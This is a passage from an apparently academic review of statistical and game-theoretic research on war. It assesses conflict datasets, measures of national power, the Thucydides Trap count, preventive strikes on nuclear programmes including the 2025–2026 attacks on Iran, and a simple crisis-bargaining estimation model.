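|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, interstate wars | Wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months | 95 wars from 1816 to 2007 |
| Militarized Interstate Disputes | Threats, displays and uses of force by one state against another | More than 2,000 disputes since 1816 |
| International Crisis Behavior | Episodes in which leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a raised chance of fighting | Roughly 500 crises since 1918 |
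| Uppsala Conflict Data Program | Armed conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year | 61 active conflicts involving a government in 2024, most of them within a single country |

Each threshold suits some questions better than others. The Falklands War of 1982 only just qualifies as a war under the first definition, while a naval patrol that seizes a foreign fishing boat can count as a militarized dispute. A model of how governments decide to risk a major war may not apply to such seizures, so its failure to predict militarized disputes would be weak evidence against it. The crisis data are closest to the situation in the models because they depend on what leaders believed, but historians have to reconstruct those beliefs from what leaders said and did.

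Researchers then usually turn the list of conflicts into a table with one row for each pair of states in each year. This adds the peaceful cases, which helps with selection, but it also splits a world war into dozens of pairs. Treating each pair as separate evidence makes the sample look much more informative than it is.

### Is the standard measure of power any good?

To test almost any model of war, researchers need an estimate of p, the chance that A would win. Most rely on the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), also from the Correlates of War project. It averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Researchers often use the capability ratio, which compares two countries' scores, as a stand-in for p.

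The index gives all six components equal weight, so counts of people make up half of the score, and steel counts for as much in the age of missiles as it did in the age of battleships. The data also vary in quality. Identifiable sources support about 95 per cent of the energy figures but only 44 per cent of the iron and steel figures.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested whether the capability ratio predicts who prevails in militarized disputes and found it "barely better than random guessing". They then gave the same underlying data to a combination of machine-learning methods, which could weight the components in whatever way best predicted the outcomes. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio. Replacing the usual measure with the DOE score in 18 earlier analyses usually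 improved the fit, including for cases not used to estimate the model.

This casts doubt on a lot of earlier work. If the capability ratio is mostly noise, a study that finds no link between power and war may have found only that steel and population are poor measures of power. The DOE score is also closer to what the models require, because it directly estimates the probability of winning. But Carroll and Kenkel had to estimate that probability from disputes that governments chose to enter, few of which became wars. The score is an extrapolation for two states that have never had a dispute, perhaps because one would obviously lose.

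The new measure also changed a substantive result. Carroll and Kenkel used it to repeat a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues on how power and the existing division of benefits together affect conflict. Contrary to the original conclusion, conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest share of the benefits was much stronger than the other. With full information, the weaker state should hand over some of what it holds, as in the earlier example of the disputed territory. A mismatch between power and benefits therefore gives the stronger state a reason to make demands, but whether a demand leads to war depends on something else. This fits Gartzke's view that visible factors identify the states that might fight.

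### One dataset, two answers

Even with a better measure, researchers still have to decide how to set up the comparison. *The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching text, uses CINC scores and confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014 to compare two older theories. According to balance-of-power theory, equal power keeps the peace and strong states start fights. According to power transition theory, equal power is dangerous and weaker, rising states start the fights.

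In data with two entries per year for each pair of countries, one for each possible attacker, stronger countries start more confrontations, as balance-of-power theory predicts. In data with one entry per pair per year, unequal pairs have fewer confrontations, as power transition theory predicts. The text presents these results as contradictory and does not explain them.

The two theories may not conflict. Suppose that each country in an equal pair has a 1 per cent chance of starting a confrontation in a given year, while in an unequal pair the stronger has a 1.2 per cent chance and the weaker 0.3 per cent. Stronger countries then start more confrontations, but the total risk is about 1.5 per cent for the unequal pair and 2 per cent for the equal one. In this example, one theory is right about which country starts a confrontation, and the other about which pairs are more likely to have one.

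The estimated effect of power is tiny. By the text's estimates, doubling a country's power relative to its rival raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6 per cent, while a shared border or a short sea crossing raises them more than twentyfold. The offer game predicts a negligible effect of power, but a bad measure of power would also produce one, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

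### Too few great wars

Wars between great powers are the ones people most want to understand, and they are the rarest. One reasonable list of wars since 1816 in which great powers fought each other directly has nine entries: the Crimean War, the wars of Italian and German unification in 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War, the Soviet-Japanese fighting of 1939, the Second World War, and the Korean War if China counts as a great power. Nine cases are too few for any statistical method to estimate the separate effects of power, costs, uncertainty and commitment.

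It is hard to tell even whether such wars have become less likely. None has started since 1950. If nine wars had fallen at random over the 210 years from 1816 to 2026, the chance that none would fall in the last 76 is about 2 per cent. This figure makes the evidence for a change look stronger than it is, since people became interested in the period because it was peaceful. The chance of a gap of at least 76 years somewhere in the record is about 17 per cent. Neither calculation allows for the tendency of wars to cluster, and adding or removing a couple of wars from the list would change both.

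Deaths in war are even more uneven than the timing of wars. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He built on the work of the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who had noticed that wars seem to start at random and that their sizes, measured in deaths, follow a power law. Under a power law, multiplying the size of a war by ten always divides its likelihood by the same number. On Clauset's estimate, above a certain threshold, a war at least ten times a given size is about 30 per cent as likely as a war of at least that size, and a war at least a thousand times that size is about 2.6 per cent as likely.

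Roughly one in forty of the wars above the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths should kill more than seven million soldiers. If twenty wars pass the threshold over several decades, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them reaches seven million, even if the world has become no safer. Clauset found that the relative peace since 1945 was not unusual if the risks of war never change, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could show a real trend.

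This doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) says that the small number of wars weakens any test and is probably part of the reason the wait would be so long. A test that needs another century to detect an improvement would miss even quite a large one today. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård used the whole range of war sizes instead of only the largest and found evidence of a change, most likely around 1950.

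Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) separates how often states start conflicts from how far those conflicts escalate. After adjusting for the number of states in a position to fight each other, he found that states used force more often over much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and less often after the Cold War. He found no comparable decline in the tendency of wars to escalate once they start. On his account, a long run of small wars offers little reassurance, because any of them could have become a large one.

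Because great wars are rare, researchers often test their models on smaller conflicts and assume that the same causes apply. The data on war sizes give some reason to doubt this. The power law does not fit well below 7,061 deaths, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* suggests that small and large wars may therefore come about in different ways. Adding civil wars, which were about three times as numerous as interstate wars over the period, would enlarge the sample but require an even bigger assumption about shared causes.

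### Forecasting as a test

A model may match past wars only because it was fitted to their chance features. A stricter test is out-of-sample prediction, in which researchers use the model to forecast cases they did not use to build it.

Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke (2010) made the case for testing models by their predictions in *The Perils of Policy by P-value*. Researchers usually take a factor seriously if its association with war is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so strong. With thousands of observations, a factor can pass this test and still barely help predict where war will break out. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke re-examined two of the most influential statistical models of civil war. The model by James Fearon and David Laitin didn't give a probability above one half to any of the 107 outbreaks of civil war in its data.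 Some of the factors that the original studies had emphasised added very little to the accuracy of the predictions.

The 50 per cent threshold is a harsh standard for rare events. If the true risk of civil war in a fragile country is 8 per cent a year, a perfect model will estimate 8 per cent, which is below the threshold even in the years when war breaks out. A fairer test is whether war follows about 8 per cent of the time when the model estimates an 8 per cent risk, and whether the model can distinguish countries with an 8 per cent risk from those with a 1 per cent risk.

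The best-known academic forecasting project, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), has moved in this direction. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run it and publish monthly forecasts of conflict deaths up to three years ahead, for countries and for small squares on the map. They have also organised competitions. In the first, 15 teams forecast changes in the level of violence. Håvard Hegre, Paola Vesco and Michael Colaresi found in *Lessons from an Escalation Prediction Competition* (2022) that the best approach would be to combine many of the entries instead of picking a single winner.

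*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition that asked entrants to give a probability for each possible death toll. This suits heavy-tailed data much better than a single best guess, because a forecast of 200 deaths is not very informative if there is also a 2 per cent chance of 20,000. Entrants had to submit forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began, and the organisers compared them with simple benchmarks.

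But most of the violence that VIEWS covers is in civil wars, and much of it is in wars already under way. Last month's deaths are a good guide to next month's, whatever started the war. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, point out that outbreaks in previously peaceful countries are much harder to forecast. Bargaining models are mostly meant to explain why wars start.

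Forecasts of conflict between states have done worse. *Catching the trigger*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, tried to predict interstate conflict using news-based records of events between countries from 1995 to 2014. It concludes that its models of conflict onset are unusable for early warning, even though the researchers had made the test easier than real forecasting by artificially balancing the numbers of peaceful and violent cases.

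The usefulness of a model's alarms depends on how common conflict is in the cases it is tested on. If a model catches 90 per cent of conflicts and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of peaceful cases, nine in ten of its alarms are correct when half the cases are conflicts. When one case in a thousand is a conflict, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Wars are rarer still, since about 190 states form roughly 18,000 pairs and a new interstate war has begun about every two years. A forecast of peace for every pair in every year would almost always be right, but it would be useless because it would miss every war.

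Gartzke's argument implies that outbreaks of war should be hard to predict from public information, so failure to forecast them doesn't refute bargaining theory. It is also weak evidence for the theory, because a theory that explained nothing about war would forecast badly too. A more informative test would take a quantity that matters in the theory, such as how much rivals know about each other's costs, and check whether adding it improves forecasts of new cases. Carroll and Kenkel did something similar for power, and the improvement they found shows that researchers had been measuring power badly. Nobody has an equally good measure of what governments don't know.

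## Do shifts in power lead to war between states?

Commitment problems should be easier to find in the historical record than private information, because both governments can see them. If states attack rivals that are about to become much stronger, anyone who could measure the coming shift should be able to predict some wars. The preventive-war model also predicts that the declining side will attack, and that shifts below a certain size won't lead to war. These predictions are hard to test because they require measuring a shift in power that hasn't happened yet.

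### Twelve wars in sixteen power transitions

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the phrase "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The phrase refers to the ancient historian's claim that the growth of Athens, and Sparta's fear of it, made war inevitable. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), from Harvard's Belfer Center, which Allison directed, lists sixteen such rivalries since the late fifteenth century. Twelve of them ended in war, which is the best-known figure on this subject. Allison has written that, judging by this record, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not".

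The numbers alone would support Allison. If every rivalry had an even chance of ending in war, twelve or more wars in sixteen would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. But that calculation assumes that the choice of rivalries had nothing to do with whether they ended in war, and Allison's team had no fixed rule for choosing them. The team followed leading historians' judgements about which powers were rising and which were ruling, and concedes in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* that there is no agreed measure of national power. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the project noted that it never formally defined "rising" or "ruling".

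Allison's team replies that selection bias can't arise, because they tried to include every case since 1500 rather than a sample. That defence works only if a clear definition determines which rivalries count as cases. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, asks why the list includes Germany's displacement of Britain and France since the 1990s but not the United States taking over France's role in Indochina. He also points out that the project's website named fourteen further candidates, seven of which ended in war. Adding them gives 19 wars in 30 rivalries. If each rivalry had an even chance of ending in war, there would be at least 19 wars about 10 per cent of the time. Among the cases since the mid-twentieth century, one in seven led to war.

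Hanania also objects that the list contains only countries that had already become antagonists. He compares this to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar and then counting how many get into fights. The list leaves out countries that grew quickly without challenging anyone militarily, as Japan did after the Second World War.

Even a perfect list of power transitions could not show whether transitions cause wars, because it would lack a comparison group. Allison would also need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other, and to compare periods of equal length. Allison's case file has a single entry for the Habsburgs and the Ottomans, with wars running from 1526 to 1699. Two hostile neighbours with a 2 per cent chance of going to war each year have a 76 per cent chance of fighting at least once in seventy years, whether or not their relative power changes.

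Some of the twelve wars don't fit the preventive-war model, which predicts that the declining side will attack. France does fit, since King Francis I encouraged his allies to invade Habsburg lands in the hope of reversing the rise of Charles V. But the Ottomans were rising when they besieged Vienna in 1529, and so was Sweden when it invaded northern Germany in 1630. A count that treats all these wars alike therefore doesn't test the model. Allison accepts that his list is too small to establish regularities and says he only wanted to explore a phenomenon. That is reasonable, but it means the figure doesn't give the odds of a war between the United States and China.

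### Measuring the shift that leaders expected

A better test would include pairs of states that stayed at peace and would measure the shift in power that leaders expected at the time. Researchers can't use the shift that followed instead, because a successful preventive war keeps the expected shift from happening.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast states' future power. They used the forecasts to estimate each state's expected chance of winning a future war. Across pairs of states, they found that a rise in one state's expected chance made the other more likely to start a war against it.

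This result is much more informative than Allison's count. It includes a prediction about who attacks, and it goes against Gartzke's strongest claim, that factors both sides can see shouldn't predict war. It doesn't altogether rule out private information as a cause, because a country whose power is changing fast may also be harder for its rivals to assess, and the extra uncertainty could lead to war even if nobody worried about the future.

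The main difficulty with Bell and Johnson's study is that a statistical forecast can differ from what a leader believed, because the leader was mistaken or had secret information. Some evidence suggests that leaders extrapolate from recent trends, even when the trends are about to end. Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) cites a 1990 survey in which 63 per cent of American leaders called economic competition with Japan a "critical threat". Japan's economy soon stagnated, and the fear faded.

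An average effect also doesn't show how large a shift must be to lead to war. In the model, a shift too small to exceed the savings from peace should have no effect, and a slightly larger one could make war certain. A researcher could find that expected shifts raise the risk of war on average even if only a few very large shifts led to war and the rest were harmless.

### Do preventive wars last longer and kill more?

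Weisiger tests a different implication of the model. If two states fight because they disagree about who is stronger, the war should end once the fighting has settled the question. A state that fights to prevent its own decline has the same reason to fight after six months as it had at the start, unless it has crushed its rival or the decline has already happened. Wars caused by commitment problems should therefore be unusually long and deadly. By Weisiger's count, the 10 per cent of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 per cent of all battle deaths over the past two centuries.

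He uses data on 103 wars between states, though missing information reduces this to 86 or 77 in the main analyses. To measure the fear of decline, he compares the ratio of the two sides' CINC scores just before the war with the ratio ten years earlier. If one side was twice as strong as the other ten years before the war and one and a half times as strong just before it, the ratio fell by a quarter and the shift is 0.25, which is close to the median in his data.

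Larger shifts before a war go with worse wars on all three of his measures, which are duration, battle deaths and government spending. His estimates compare a war at the tenth percentile of prewar shifts with one at the ninetieth, with other factors at typical values:

| | Small prewar shift | Large prewar shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under two months | About half a year |
| Chance of lasting more than a year | About 6 per cent | More than a third |
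| Chance of more than 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1 per cent | About 10 per cent |

Weisiger also separates wars that ended in a settlement from those that ended because one side could no longer fight. Large shifts in power make settlements slower but conquests quicker. As the shift grows from small to large, the estimated chance that a war ends in conquest rises from just over 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The chance that one side adopts a strategy of manoeuvre, such as a blitzkrieg, rises from about 5 to 35 per cent. A declining state that needs a decisive victory has good reason to gamble on such a strategy, so these findings fit the commitment explanation better than the idea that changes in power simply make wars worse.

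He also tries to distinguish commitment problems from private information directly. Heavy fighting should reveal each side's strength quickly, but this should lead to an early settlement only if disagreement about strength keeps the war going. In his data, intense wars settle faster when the prewar shift in power was small, and especially slowly when it was large. This is the most useful comparison in the statistical part of the book because the two explanations predict different results. It is also one of the least certain, since the difference is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

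There are three reasons for caution about the rest. Weisiger finds a significant relationship between the prewar shift and how destructive a war is only when he controls for other factors, such as terrain and the number of participants, though with his standard controls the result survives many changes to the analysis. Carroll and Kenkel found that the CINC scores he uses are barely better than guessing at predicting the outcomes of disputes. And a past shift may lead states to expect either a further shift or a reversal. China's rise leads Americans to expect China to rise further, but Iran's collapse after the 1979 revolution led Iraq to expect Iran to recover, which gave Iraq, the temporarily stronger side, the motive to attack. Weisiger's measure counts both kinds of shift equally, so it can't show whether the side with the most to fear started the war.

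Weisiger checked the measure against historical cases and found that it is wrong for some of them. The Iran-Iraq War and the German invasion of the Soviet Union correctly score high. But the Crimean War scores low, even though Britain fought it partly because it feared Russia would take Constantinople. The war between Vietnam and Cambodia scores high, although there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline.

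A larger limitation is that he studies only wars, so he can't show whether shifts in power make war more likely to begin. Selection could also account for part of the pattern. If declining states attack only when the stakes are enormous, the wars that follow large shifts will be the ones that both sides care about most. Those wars would be long and bloody even if fear of the future did nothing to prevent a settlement.

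Gartzke had argued that states would foresee how terrible preventive wars would be and settle instead. Weisiger's evidence supports the first half of that argument, but some states evidently fought anyway.

### When the coming shift is nuclear

Some scholars question whether large enough shifts happen often. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, concedes that the shifts his argument requires may seem implausibly large. A state hit by an economic shock can spend a bigger share of its remaining wealth on its army, so the balance of power may change less than the balance of wealth. He also thinks the models are too general to show which values are realistic. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare".

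Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. A country that acquires them can threaten terrible damage to a rival with a far better army. Rivals can also roughly predict when this will happen, and their intelligence agencies put a lot of effort into doing so. Nuclear programmes are therefore the best available test of the model, which is why *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) draws on the same research.

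When a state acquires nuclear weapons, how much its rival loses depends on how strong the rival was to begin with. Suppose nuclear weapons would give B an even chance of winning a war against A. A stands to lose 0.4 if it would win today with probability 0.9, but only 0.1 if it would win with probability 0.6. In the two-period example from the preventive-war model, with total war costs of 0.2, A attacks in the first case but not in the second. We should therefore expect attacks to come mainly from states far stronger than their targets. Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) is about this connection between unequal power, early nuclear capability and preventive conflict.

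Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that this was more likely when the two states had fought each other violently before, the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Their estimate for previous violence is 2.845 on the scale of their statistical model, with an uncertainty range of about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the original code on the original data and got the same number. This rules out an arithmetic error, but they didn't check whether other reasonable analyses of the data would give a similar answer.

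These findings fit the preventive-war model reasonably well. A state stands to lose more if a country that has attacked it before gets the bomb than if a country with no such history does, and in the model a bigger loss makes a state willing to fight a more destructive war. But countries with a history of violence are also more likely to attack each other for many other reasons. Some of the bombing also happened in wars that had started over something else. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War, as part of a campaign against economic and industrial targets. American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 during a war over Kuwait. Such raids show that governments want to destroy their enemies' nuclear programmes, but not that a nuclear programme can cause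 a war. Outside ongoing wars, Fuhrmann counts only a handful of attacks.

### Waiting until the last moment

Previous violence and autocracy also can't explain when a state attacks. Two countries may have been enemies for decades before one attacks the other's reactor, and both factors stay the same the whole time.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a nuclear weapons programme whose progress depends partly on luck, while a rival watches through imperfect intelligence. The rival has good reason to delay an attack, because one will be unnecessary if the programme stalls, but if it waits too long it may discover that the bomb already exists. In the model, the rival waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent.

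A simplified example shows why. A strike would cost the rival 0.1, and a nuclear-armed opponent would cost it 0.5. There is a 2 per cent chance that the bomb will arrive within the next year without warning. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that the programme will stall, and otherwise the rival will strike a year from now. Waiting then costs on average:

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.088

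This is less than the 0.1 that the rival would lose by striking today, so it waits. If the chance of a surprise rises to 10 per cent, the loss from waiting rises to 0.122 and the rival strikes now. Its enemy is no more hostile or autocratic in the second case than in the first.

Bas and Coe conclude that the progress of a nuclear weapons programme, together with intelligence estimates of that progress, explains how most confrontations between the state pursuing it and a potential attacker turned out. They say this contradicts earlier studies, but the two approaches seem compatible, because hostility could determine which programmes a state would be willing to attack, and progress when it would attack them.

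Their evidence is hard to judge because it is unclear what counts as imminent. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and Syria's reactor at al Kibar in 2007, and Fuhrmann writes that neither country was on the verge of building a weapon. A defender of the model could answer that the relevant deadline was when the reactor would start running, since bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material. That is plausible, but anyone who chooses the deadline after the attack can always pick one that fell just after it. It would be better to fix the deadline in advance from the attacker's own intelligence reports, though even these may be unreliable if officials who want a war exaggerate the danger.

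### Attacking a programme that may not exist

The preventive-war model takes the coming shift in power as given, but a country has to choose to build nuclear weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyze the effect of this choice in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* and in their article *Known Unknowns* (2014). If a rival could see the country's decision to build, the rival would attack at once, so the country wouldn't start building and there would be neither a power shift nor a war. On their account, preventive war in these cases requires uncertainty about whether the other side is arming.

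A small game shows the reasoning. B can secretly build a bomb at a cost of 0.3. A finished bomb is worth 0.5 to B and costs A 0.5. A can strike at a cost of 0.1, and the strike always destroys the programme if there is one. (The strike also does other damage to B, but B suffers that whether or not it is building, so it doesn't affect B's decision.)

If A can see what B is doing, B doesn't build, because it would lose the 0.3 and get nothing. If A can't see, B can't be certain not to build, because then A would never strike and B would do better to cheat. B can't be certain to build either, because then A would always strike. In equilibrium, B builds 20 per cent of the time and A strikes 40 per cent of the time. A is willing to do either, because it loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average by leaving B alone, the same as it loses by striking. B is also indifferent, because a bomb that survives 60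 per cent of the time is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as B gives up to build it.

Since A can't tell when B is building, four out of five of its strikes hit a country without a bomb programme. If strikes work only half the time, B builds 40 per cent of the time, A strikes 80 per cent of the time, and three out of five strikes hit a country without a programme. This illustrates one of Debs and Monteiro's more surprising conclusions, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming.

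Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States and its allies justified the invasion largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and afterwards found no active nuclear weapons programme. The invasion looks like a blunder in the simple preventive-war model, since there was no coming shift in power to prevent, but in Debs and Monteiro's model it could have been a reasonable gamble given the information available at the time.

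The model is consistent with almost any result of a search for weapons. Its claim about transparency is easier to test, and the evidence from Iraq casts some doubt on it. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. This is consistent with the model if American officials doubted the inspectors, or expected Iraq to start again once the troops massed on its border had gone home, but not if they wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found.

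Bas and Coe are less optimistic about transparency. In their model, better monitoring can encourage a country to seek nuclear weapons, probably because a rival with good intelligence can safely wait longer before attacking, which makes the early stages of a programme less risky. Studies of how inspections affect the risk of war should therefore distinguish programmes that are just starting from those nearly complete.

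If fear of attack stops countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, the cases where the model works best will also be missing from the data. A government that considered building a bomb but dropped the idea because it expected an air raid may leave no record of this outside its own archives.

### Why some attackers held back

The existing cases allow a rough comparison between programmes that states attacked and programmes that the United States or the Soviet Union considered attacking but did not.

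| Programme | Potential attacker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor, the centrepiece of the programme. |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Israel bombed the al Kibar reactor before it started operating. The United States had declined to do it. |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Both bombed enrichment plants and other sites, some of them deep underground. |
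| China, early 1960s | United States | President Kennedy considered options that included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964. |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Soviet leaders considered a strike during a border crisis, when China already had nuclear weapons. |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a nuclear plant, and the United States did not take up the idea. |
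| North Korea, 1994 | United States | American officials prepared to risk a war, but a deal ended the crisis for a time. |

In most of these cases the potential attacker was far stronger than the target and expected a large shift, so the size of the shift doesn't explain why some programmes survived. The likely harm from an attack and its chances of success seem to matter more. Iraq and Syria each had one crucial facility, which Israel could destroy in a single raid. The raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. American officials thought attacks on China and North Korea could do great harm, and an attack on China in 1969 would have risked nuclear retaliation.

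Syria offers the clearest comparison, because two governments considered bombing the same reactor at the same time. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed it with "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it alone, and few leaders condemned the raid. Israel had much more to lose from waiting than the United States did, because it had fought several wars with Syria and was within easy reach of a Syrian bomb. The two decisions are roughly what the model predicts, although Bush had an incentive to present his reasons favorably.

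Fuhrmann and Kreps, however, report in their abstract that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deters states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with the cases. In the 1980s, for example, India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, partly because it expected condemnation. One possible explanation is that their data group together attacks and serious consideration of attacks. A government might consider an attack because the threat is severe, then reject it for fear of retaliation or condemnation. If so, these fears would have little effect on whether a case enters the data but a large effect on whether the government attacks. Analysing the two steps separately could test this explanation, but the data include very few attacks.

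Bargaining also ended one of the crises. In 1994 North Korea agreed to limit its programme in a deal known as the Agreed Framework, although William Perry, then the US defence secretary, later said that officials had been "prepared to risk a war to stop" the programme. In the model, a rising state should offer a deal that restricts the source of its future power, if it can make the offer credible. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that such deals tend to come either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous to the state seeking the bomb, even though the punishment for breaking it is immediate attack rather than sanctions. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and carry on with its programme.

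### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Nine days later, American aircraft and missiles struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

In some respects this is what Bas and Coe would expect. Israel had threatened to attack for well over a decade without doing so. By 2025 Iran had, according to the IAEA, more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran was as hostile to Israel and as autocratic in 2025 as in 2012, so these factors can't explain the timing of the attack.

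But attacking Iran had also become less dangerous for Israel. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, and damaged Iran's air defences. Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria that December. Iran could hope to rebuild some of this strength, so Israel had a temporary advantage as well as a growing fear. The programme's advance and the reduced danger both made an attack more attractive, and we can't tell from one case which mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone.

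Intelligence estimates don't settle whether Israel's attack on Iran fits the model. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that American agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. The Israeli government said the threat was urgent. The attack fits the model if Israeli leaders believed that the threat was urgent, but much less well if they mainly saw a good opportunity to damage an enemy.

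A peaceful deal may well have been available, too. Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment in 2015, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying until the United States left the agreement in 2018. When Israel attacked, American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days later. In the standard model the rising state can't credibly promise to restrain itself, but in this case Iran, the rising state, also had reason to doubt American promises.

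The strikes then made Iran's programme harder to observe. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed the programme ranged from a few months, in an early intelligence assessment, to two years. Debs and Monteiro's model implies that such uncertainty makes another attack more likely, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

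The second attack is a weaker test than the first because its aims went well beyond the nuclear programme. It killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Iran retaliated in part by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a risk Fuhrmann had warned of years earlier. Levy's *Preventive War* describes the logic of prevention as "better now than later" and treats it as a motive that can operate alongside others. Finding out how much it mattered in 2025 and 2026 would require records of what Israeli and American leaders expected to happen if they waited, and most of those records are still secret.

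## Can a model's own quantities be estimated from data?

Researchers can't directly observe how much a government would lose by fighting or by backing down, but these losses affect its behaviour, so they may be able to infer them from what it does. If hostile neighbours never challenge a small country, for instance, they probably expect it to fight. Structural estimation formalises this inference. The researcher writes down a game whose unknown payoffs depend on measured traits of the states, such as their wealth or alliances. The researcher then calculates the probability of each outcome and finds the payoffs that make the recorded history most likely.

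Signorino (1999) argued in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* that political scientists needed statistical methods that account for how governments anticipate each other's moves. Their theories included this anticipation, but their statistical methods usually ignored it.

### A crisis game with two moves

Suppose A decides whether to challenge B. If A doesn't, nothing changes and A gets 0. If A does, B either yields, which is worth 3 to A, or resists, which means a war worth −3 to A. Let w be how much better war is for B than yielding, so w is negative if B would rather yield.

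With these payoffs alone, the outcome would be certain. If w is −1, B always yields, so A always challenges. Real governments are less predictable, so structural models add a random error to each payoff. With the errors that researchers most often assume, the chance that B resists is:

r = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

Here e is about 2.718. A can't see B's error, but it knows r, so it expects a challenge to be worth 3(1 − r) − 3r on average. Call this v. The chance that A challenges has the same form:

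c = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

War happens only if A challenges and B resists, so its probability is c × r. If w is −1, B resists 27 per cent of challenges. A challenge is then worth about 1.39 to A, so A challenges 80 per cent of the time, and the probability of war is 0.8 × 0.27, or 22 per cent.

| w (B's payoff from war minus its payoff from yielding) | B resists if challenged | A challenges | War |
|---|---|---|---|
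| −3 | 5% | 94% | 4% |
| −2 | 12% | 91% | 11% |
| −1 | 27% | 80% | 22% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 88% | 9% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 6% | 6% |

As B becomes more willing to fight, war at first becomes more likely, because B resists more often, but eventually becomes less likely, because A stops challenging.

A basic logit, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes, can't show this because it assumes that a factor always pushes the chance of war in the same direction. Given many cases spread evenly over the seven rows, it would predict a chance of war between 12 and 14 per cent in every row. The researcher would conclude that B's willingness to fight hardly matters, although it changes the risk of war more than fivefold. The regression would suggest that willingness to fight causes war if most of the cases came from the top half of the table, and that it prevents war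 if most came from the bottom half.

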